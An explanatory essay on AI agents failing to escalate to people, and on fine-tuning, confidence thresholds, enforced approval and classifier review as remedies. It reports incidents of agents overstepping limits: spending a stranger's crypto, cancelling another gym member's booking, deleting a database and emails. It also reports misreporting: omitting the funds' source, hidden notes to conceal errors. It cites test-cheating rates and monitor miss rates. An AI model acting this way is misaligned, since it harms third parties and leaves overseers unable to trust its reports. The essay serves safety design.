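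The model first tried the services that give out free test currency and got nothing. It then wrote a script to find the accounts belonging to publicly known recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a wallet. The script covered 362 addresses, one of which had enough money. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning at this point: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that the currency had no value, concluded "Fine", and spent them. Its final report left out where the money had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

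Unlike the PocketOS agent, this model noticed a reason to stop, but it misjudged whether the doubt was serious enough to escalate. OpenAI concluded, as Engadget reports, that a model can substitute "its own judgment about likely harm" for permission from the account's owner. This is a worrying weakness in reasoning guardrails such as "consider the potential impact of your actions", because the model did consider the impact and correctly found it to be tiny. A rule about ownership would have fitted better, such as "if an account belongs to someone else, stop, even if using it seems harmless".

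None of the three articles mentions a person the model could have asked during training. Having no one to ask may have made things worse, since GPT-5 cheated far less in *ImpossibleBench* when it could flag a task for a human.

Other OpenAI models have got around obstacles in similar ways. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes a model that found a programming key online while answering a routine question and used it without permission. Another had to cite a web source for something it had worked out with code, so it uploaded its own file to the internet.

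### A rule that nobody gave

Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, had OpenClaw book his gym classes. Willison identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the original ABC News report, in which the agent found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Accounts differ on whether the agent used this method or only offered to. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether he could move to the top.

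The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reproduces the agent's message: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Andrew asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

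ASD (2026), the country's cyber security agency, pointed out in a notice the next day that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal. He hadn't forbidden it either. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* argues that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating", and proposes a line for future prompts that limits the agent to an ordinary user's options and forbids it to alter other people's bookings or do anything irreversible without asking. That would cover this case, though it is easy to write the right rule afterwards. The ban on irreversible actions might not have been enough by itself, because the agent seems to have learned that the removal was irreversible only when Andrew asked it to restore the booking.

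The agent also described its action as a test. Andrew had only asked whether something was possible, and the agent answered by doing it to a real person. Kimi K3 made a similar mistake when it changed files for users who had only asked questions. A rule to "confirm before acting" needs to state that trying something on a live system counts as acting.

Asking Andrew wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because he had no right to give away a stranger's place, just as OpenAI had no right to approve spending from a stranger's account. Most escalation instructions tell the AI to ask the user, which works when the user owns whatever is at stake. When someone outside the conversation owns it, the instruction has to either name someone who can approve the action or state that the user can't.

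### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Crane calls the PocketOS agent's reply a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised some skepticism about the story because some details came from the chatbot.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an answer from the text in its context, which by then includes the commands it ran, the damage and usually an angry question. The answer might be right, but an apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of that text whatever caused the mistake. In the PocketOS reply, the agent even listed the git rule as broken, and to make that rule apply it argued that deleting a volume is worse than a destructive git command.

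Yue's agent also admitted afterwards that it had violated her instructions. If she is right about compaction, the instruction was no longer in its context when it deleted the email, and it could have relearned the rule only from her or from a stored log. An agent that had kept the rule and ignored it could have written the same apology, so we can't tell from the apology which happened. The agent added that it had saved a hard rule to its memory and that "It won't happen again." The promise has no effect by itself, but the saved rule may help if the harness loads it into later conversations.

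Investigators can use logs to confirm which command an agent ran and which rules were in its prompt, but not its claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted, as in the cryptocurrency case, is better evidence than a later explanation because neither the outcome nor an accusation can have influenced it, though it still isn't a complete record of what produced the decision.

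Models may also leave out things that count against them, as the cryptocurrency model did in its final report. Martin reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users.

A replay would be a much better test of the cause. Yue could have restored the conversation to the point just after compaction and run it fifty times with her instruction added to the summary and fifty times without. If the agent deleted email often without the instruction and hardly ever with it, she would have good evidence that losing the instruction caused the deletions. None of the accounts of the four incidents describes anyone running such a test.

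### Long conversations, long lists and competing instructions

Compaction is risky for escalation rules because a summary has to leave out most of the conversation. A user may state the rule once, in half a sentence, before the agent reads hundreds of emails. The summariser then has to recognise that this half-sentence matters more than any of the emails. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten. Once dropped from a summary, it won't reappear unless someone repeats it. The conflicts that never reached the lead agent in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* were lost in a similar way.

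Notes that a model writes for itself can also add instructions. Martin reports that OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including one to disregard its constraints. If a harness loads such notes into later conversations, they compete with the developer's rules, and the developer may never have seen the notes.

Even when nothing has been cut, a prompt can contain more rules than the model reliably follows. If a prompt has 50 rules and the model follows each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them only 61% of the time. *EnterpriseRAG* tested models with long lists of business instructions, and the rules they often broke included those requiring them to refuse, which are the closest to an escalation rule. The study doesn't isolate the length of the list as the cause. Escalation rules also apply rarely, so a shop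 might take weeks to notice that its agent had stopped escalating, whereas it would notice within an hour if the agent stopped greeting customers properly.

The list of instructions tends to grow after incidents. TechRadar's writer adds a line to every prompt, Yue's agent saves a new hard rule, and a developer puts a rule in capitals after a bad week. Each addition addresses the last accident and gives the model one more instruction to keep track of.

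Some of the instructions will also conflict. The model receives the system prompt, the project's files, the user's messages and the agent's own notes all as text. Models are trained to give the developer's text priority over the user's, but this learned habit can fail. If a customer insists on an immediate $800 refund and the system prompt requires refunds above $500 to go to a supervisor, the model has to rank the two instructions correctly every time. Instructions to persist make this harder, and Yue suspected that a leftover instruction of this kind might have contributed to her case. Recognising a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, as Kimi K3 showed with the locked files.

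The task often has an advantage over the escalation rule because the agent is reminded of it more often. Every failed command shows the agent that the job is unfinished, but nothing reminds it of the rule. This may be one reason the instruction to stop had so little effect on the large projects in *ImpossibleBench*, where each failed test gave the agent a reason to try again.

Finally, wording can fail in two ways that need different remedies. Some rules leave out a case, as the PocketOS git rule did by not mentioning databases. Rephrasing that rule would help only if the new wording were broader, for example "any command that deletes data". A developer can find such gaps by reading the rule and imagining cases it leaves out. Other rules cover the case, but the model's behavior depends on the phrasing. This problem only shows up in tests, as when a paraphrase changed how often Moon's small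 models abstained.

### How small failure rates add up

If an agent breaks its escalation rule with probability $f$ each time the rule applies, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ cases is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time, its failure rate $f$ is 0.01, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 cases is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

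| How often the agent follows the rule | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Only cases that should reach a person count towards $n$. If a shop handles 2,000 refunds a month and 5% of them need a supervisor, $n$ is 100 a month. To keep the chance of missing any escalation in a month to 5%, the agent would have to follow the rule in about 99.95% of those cases.

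Testing for that level of reliability takes many cases. Even with GPT-5.6 Terra's perfect record on the rule about locked files, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 cases would be 95%. The shop would need roughly 6,000 test cases without a failure to be fairly confident of 99.95% reliability.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases in each session, loses its rule at the start of one session in a hundred, and otherwise follows it perfectly. It still follows the rule in 99% of cases overall, but the chance of any failure in a given session is 1% rather than the 63% the formula gives. When it loses the rule, it gets all 100 cases wrong. The failure in Yue's inbox looked more like this, since the agent behaved well for weeks and then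 deleted hundreds of emails in one go.

*ImpossibleBench* contains some evidence of this clustering. With a single submission, models cheated on an average of 33% of the impossible tasks. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, the rate rose only to 38%. If each submission had been an independent chance to cheat, a second one alone would have raised the rate to 55%. Not every run would have used the extra attempts, but the small increase suggests that cheating depended much more on the model and the task than on chance.

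So a shop can't learn much by running one easy refund through its agent a thousand times. The test cases have to vary in the ways that cause failures, such as by including conversations long enough to trigger compaction and documents that conflict in unfamiliar ways. The shop should also count both the cases that fail and the sessions that contain a failure. A supervisor has more chances to notice a problem when ten missed escalations are spread over ten sessions than when they happen in a row in one session, which can be over before anyone looks.

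## What can be added when an instruction is not enough?

Besides rewording an unreliable escalation rule, an organization can train the model to escalate, have software escalate whenever a measured confidence score is low, or have software block certain actions until a person approves them. These methods have different weaknesses.

| Addition | What decides that a person is needed | What it still depends on |
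|---|---|---|
| Training | The model | The model noticing the problem |
| Threshold outside the model | Software that reads a confidence score | A score that drops when the model is wrong |
| Enforced approval | Software that checks the type of action | A complete list of actions, and a person who reads the requests |

### Training on worked calculations

With prompting alone, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in at most 79% of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Each example included a calculation of the expected cost of acting, based on the accuracy figure in the prompt. If predictions are right 80% of the time and an error costs as much as ten reviews, acting has an expected cost of 0.20 × 10 = 2 reviews. Escalating costs only one review, so the model should escalate.

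The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with errors weighted 2 to 50 times as heavily as a review. The researchers left out film ratings to see whether the method would carry over to a new subject, and it did. They tested the fine-tuned model on all four subjects with three wordings each. It chose correctly every time in eleven of the twelve combinations, including all three about films, and 98.3% of the time in the other.

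Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the score fell to 84.7% for hotel bookings and 84.0% for loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability, because a made-up estimate often leads to the right choice. When an error counts as much as 50 reviews, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% likely to be right, so a made-up estimate of 80% leads to the right choice in most cases. When an error counts as much as four reviews, the threshold is 75%, and the right choice depends on how hard the particular case is. At that threshold, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

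So the training taught the model the calculation, but not how likely it was to be right. A shop could supply that likelihood itself, for example by recording how often the agent has been right about each type of refund and putting that number in the prompt.

### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks with missing or contradictory details and tested it on 30 others, separately for database queries and software projects. Ask-F1 itself makes a poor reward because the model would receive it only once, at the end of a task. They replaced it with a reward that also responds to each question:

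$$R = 0.3\,g - 0.1\,m + \frac{g}{G}$$

Here $g$ is the number of gaps that the agent's questions found, $G$ is the number of gaps in the task, and $m$ is the number of questions that were irrelevant or asked about a gap the agent had already filled. In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds three and asks two of these unhelpful questions gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. An agent that finds all four by asking 50 questions gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4, which is worse than the zero it would get for asking nothing.

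The reward also implies a threshold for asking. With four gaps, a successful question adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a useless one subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above about 15%. That threshold is reasonable when someone is at the keyboard, but a busy supervisor would want a larger penalty for useless questions.

Training improved recall and precision, and the model completed more tasks. A model trained only on database queries got better at asking about software projects, and vice versa, but each improved less than a model trained on the kind of task being tested. Trinh and colleagues present these gains in a chart without stating the figures. With 30 test tasks, each additional success raises the pass rate by 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.

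They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer between fields supports this, but the model may partly have learned to expect gaps. Every task in the benchmark contains several, so the model was never rewarded for recognising a complete task and asking nothing. The rise in precision is evidence that it wasn't just asking more, but a better test would be to give the trained model some complete tasks and count its questions.

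### Developers' published rules

AI companies also train their models on broader rules about behaviour. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. It adds that the moment before a destructive action is when waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. Both documents leave the model to judge how serious a mistake would be or whether an action is destructive.

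Such training doesn't prevent every overstep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. Claude deleted remote branches of a project after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. The log isn't enough to determine how often Claude would have done such things without the training. Finding out would require comparing two copies of one model, trained with and without the rules, on the same tasks.

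### Passing uncertain steps to a stronger model

Software can escalate without relying on the model to follow a rule. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model reasons about what to do next and then writes an action. The software calculates an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens:

$$u = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i$$

The score for a small model's action is $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the action and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token. If an action has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score is about 0.40. If both had a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. When the score is above a threshold, the software discards the action and has a larger model choose one instead.

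The score works better on the action than on the reasoning before it. In a test on 2,411 steps, where GPT-5.2 judged which ones were mistakes, the AUROC was 0.684 for actions and 0.616 for reasoning, neither of which is very high.

The researchers used 100 practice episodes to find a threshold that fit a budget of about five calls to the larger model per episode. The next table gives results for 400 episodes of simulated household chores in ALFWorld, where the larger model took over roughly 15% of the steps.

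| Arrangement | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with random steps going to Qwen3-480B | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Qwen3-80B, with uncertain steps going to Qwen3-480B | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

The combination did about as well as the large model for less than a third of the cost. But handing over steps at random achieved most of the improvement. The extra 3 points from choosing uncertain steps are within the margin of error for this pair of models, although choosing by uncertainty beat random choice in every pair tested. In MiniGrid, a simulated maze, help from GPT-5.2 raised Qwen3-80B's success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, still below the 99.0% that GPT-5.2 reached by itself.

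In ALFWorld, the small model most often handed over to the larger model late in an episode, after it had got into difficulty. That is fine when the larger model can still find the right cupboard, but a handover after the agent had paid a refund would be too late. Five calls per episode is affordable only because the helper is a computer. At $5 per decision, a person would have cost $10,000 for the same 400 episodes.

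### Passing uncertain decisions to a person

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) applies a similar method to a sales office. Its system handles changes to price quotes, such as when a customer asks for a larger discount. It decides whether to commit to the new terms, commit with conditions or hold, and separately decides whether to escalate to a human manager.

Ordinary code calculates every price and profit margin. If the discount exceeds 8% or the margin falls below 5%, the case goes to the manager whatever the model answers. In the other cases, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model answers multiple-choice questions, and the software measures the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the options. Liu and Du used earlier cases to find confidence thresholds above which the model was wrong no more than 10% of the time. If the model's confidence is below the threshold, a second model answers,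 and if its confidence is also too low, the salesperson decides.

They tested the system on 1,512 decisions in simulated negotiations.

| Who made the decision | Share |
|---|---|
| The manager, because of a fixed rule | 42.5% |
| The salesperson, because confidence was low | 19.5% |
| The manager, because the model confidently chose to escalate | 3.5% |
| The system alone | 34.5% |

The paper reports that the system settled 38.0% of decisions automatically, but that figure includes the 53 cases in the third row, which still take up a manager's time. Only 11 of those 53 escalations were justified.

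In 89.4% of the 574 decisions that Liu and Du count as automatic, the system was right about whether to commit, the same rate as a simple program that applied the pricing rules. But 15 of its commitments fell below the minimum margin the next day, compared with 26 of the program's. The whole test included 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered. The simple program missed all of them, while the system sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15.

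These results also support measuring a model's confidence instead of prompting the model for it. The calibration error for commit decisions was 0.018 when software read the option probabilities and 0.125 when the same model output its confidence as a number.

The second model added little for the time it took. It settled only 1.5% of the commit decisions, and in a smaller test it matched the first model on all 53 decisions that the first had been confident about. It took 47 seconds per decision, compared with under 3.

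Liu and Du built the negotiations from public data and didn't measure how long people spent on the cases sent to them. Nearly two-thirds of the decisions still went to a person. At that rate, the shop's supervisor would have to review about 1,300 of 2,000 refunds a month.

A threshold outside the model also can't correct for evidence that the model never saw, such as a policy page it didn't open.

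### Actions that should always wait for approval

Enforced approval doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. The PocketOS agent was wrong about what its command would delete, and nothing in the published account suggests that it had any doubt. If the hosting provider had required a person to approve every volume deletion, the command would have been held however confident the agent was.

The best candidates for required human approval are actions that software can recognise from the command, that are hard to undo, and that happen rarely enough for someone to read every request. Examples are deleting a database, paying more than $500 and sending customer data outside the company. Reading files and editing drafts are poor candidates because mistakes do little harm and the requests would be constant.

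Software also has to recognise the action in every form it can take. Anthropic explains that some Claude Code users allow the agent to run any Python program without asking. Such a program can delete files or send data, so this one permission bypasses most of the others. Putting the check where the action takes effect, such as in the payment system, is safer than listing every command that could cause the action.

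### When people stop reading the requests

An approval step adds no protection if the person approves everything. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic needed some that users should reject.

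In a commissioned study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People might be more careful with their own work than in a practice environment where nothing is at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout. The decline suggests that every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

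Poor attention can also make a review cost more than it saves. When the refund agent is right 82% of the time and a mistake costs $50, acting without review loses an average of $9 per refund. A supervisor who catches 13.6% of the mistakes prevents $1.22 of that loss. If her time costs $5 per review, she has to catch at least 56% of the mistakes to cover it. A reflexive click takes much less than $5 worth of time, but it gives the shop a false sense of security.

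Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This difference is a reason to ask users for one decision about a whole task instead of one about each step. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because plans leave more room for disagreement.

### Having another model review the actions

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having another model do most of the reviewing. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this option in March, and it became the default on most individual and team plans in August. A classifier checks risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action.

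In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

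In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. That is far better than 13.6%, but these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and the real oversteps in the earlier test were harder to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Review by another model replaces the agent's judgement with the reviewing model's. No person approves the action, so this isn't enforced approval in the strict sense. It helps when the agent has wrongly concluded that an action is justified, but the reviewing model can also misjudge what the user wanted.

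### The "Always" setting in Meta's Muse

Users who tire of permission prompts often switch them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. Doing so may remove more checks than they realise.

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can send email, shop and handle other errands. In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using it to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Mint, Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer his pickup address. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that the buyer arrived while Robb was away.

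Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. He had thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer. On this account, the software did what its settings allowed, but Robb thought he had agreed to something narrower.

A clearer prompt would help, but a single tap on "Always" would still grant a lot of permission. Replying to buyers, agreeing on a price and giving out a home address carry different risks. Muse could require a separate permission for each, with a minimum price and an expiry date, and always require confirmation before sharing an address.

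Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the rules as of November. Muse needs approval for every purchase, but for other tasks users can choose whether it may act without asking and for how long. Read literally, these rules wouldn't guarantee a check in Robb's case, because he was selling, not buying. PocketOS's git rule has a similar gap.

### What a useful escalation message contains

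A supervisor should be able to decide from the message without repeating the agent's work. Meta has Muse show users exactly what it is about to do. Liu and Du's system goes further by writing a brief with the current quote and up to three alternatives that meet the pricing rules. Software checks that every number in the brief matches one the code calculated. Liu and Du found no unsupported numbers in the 100 replies and briefs they examined, but they didn't test whether the briefs helped managers decide faster or better.

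The question also has to be specific, as it did in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark. "How should I handle this refund?" makes the supervisor find the problem herself. For the headphones, the agent could send this:

> **Does the seasonal notice cover purchases made on 25 November?**
> A customer wants a $180 refund on headphones after 40 days. The returns page allows 30 days. The seasonal notice allows 60 days for "holiday purchases" but gives no dates. Both documents are attached.
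> I will pay the $180 if the notice applies and refuse if it doesn't, but I won't do either until you reply. The customer expects an answer by 6 January.

The message leaves out the agent's opinion. A recommendation can save time, but it can also encourage the supervisor to approve without checking. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. People may not respond as a model does, but putting the evidence before any recommendation seems sensible.

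### If nobody replies

An agent that waits for a person needs instructions for when that person is unavailable. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. If it has no interface for asking the user, it ends the run. In a programming job, this usually only delays the work. If an agent handling a refund did the same, the customer would hear nothing, and the shop might not know that the case existed.

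The refund agent should hold the refund, tell the customer that a person is reviewing the request, and carry on with other cases. If no one replies within a set time, such as one working day, the software should send the message to a second supervisor, because an agent that has finished its run can't check for a reply. Silence should never count as approval, or the agent could get any refund approved by asking when no supervisor is available.

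Waiting can also be unsafe. In the medical scheduling example from OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, an urgent patient could come to harm while the agent waits for consent. A developer has to decide in advance what the software should do in such cases, such as telephoning a nurse after two minutes.

Slow replies often mean the system is escalating too many cases. If 25 cases arrive each day and the supervisor can review 20, a hundred will be waiting after four working weeks. The shop could set its confidence threshold by capacity, as *ReDAct* does, so that only the 20 least certain cases reach her each day. But if the costs of mistakes justify reviewing all 25, the shop would be better off finding her help.

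### The refund agent with all three additions

Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refunds a month. It fine-tunes the agent's model on past cases. In some, two policies conflict and the right response is to escalate. In others, the policies differ but the customer qualifies under both. Before each decision, the software has the model choose between "pay" and "refuse" and escalates if neither option has a probability of at least 90%. The payment system holds every refund above $500 for the supervisor.

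An $800 refund for a broken television goes to her no matter how confident the model is. A $180 refund for headphones doesn't trigger the payment rule. If the agent has read both the returns page and the seasonal notice, the model might give "pay" a probability of 55%, so the software escalates. But if the agent stopped at the returns page, "refuse" might get 97%. The software wouldn't escalate that answer, and there would be no payment to hold. Only the training, or an instruction to look for other policies, can help.

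The shop can narrow this gap by requiring the agent to use a separate tool to refuse. Before the tool accepts a refusal, software could search for every policy in force on the purchase date, show them all to the agent, and require it to decide again. The agent then wouldn't need to suspect that another policy exists, but the search would still have to find the seasonal notice.

If 60 refunds a month exceed $500 and another 140 fall below the confidence threshold, the supervisor has about ten to review each working day, at a cost of $1,000 a month. Reviewing all 2,000 would cost $10,000, and she would probably stop reading them properly. For another $250, she could check 50 randomly chosen refusals that the system let through. If 2% of refusals were wrong, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one.
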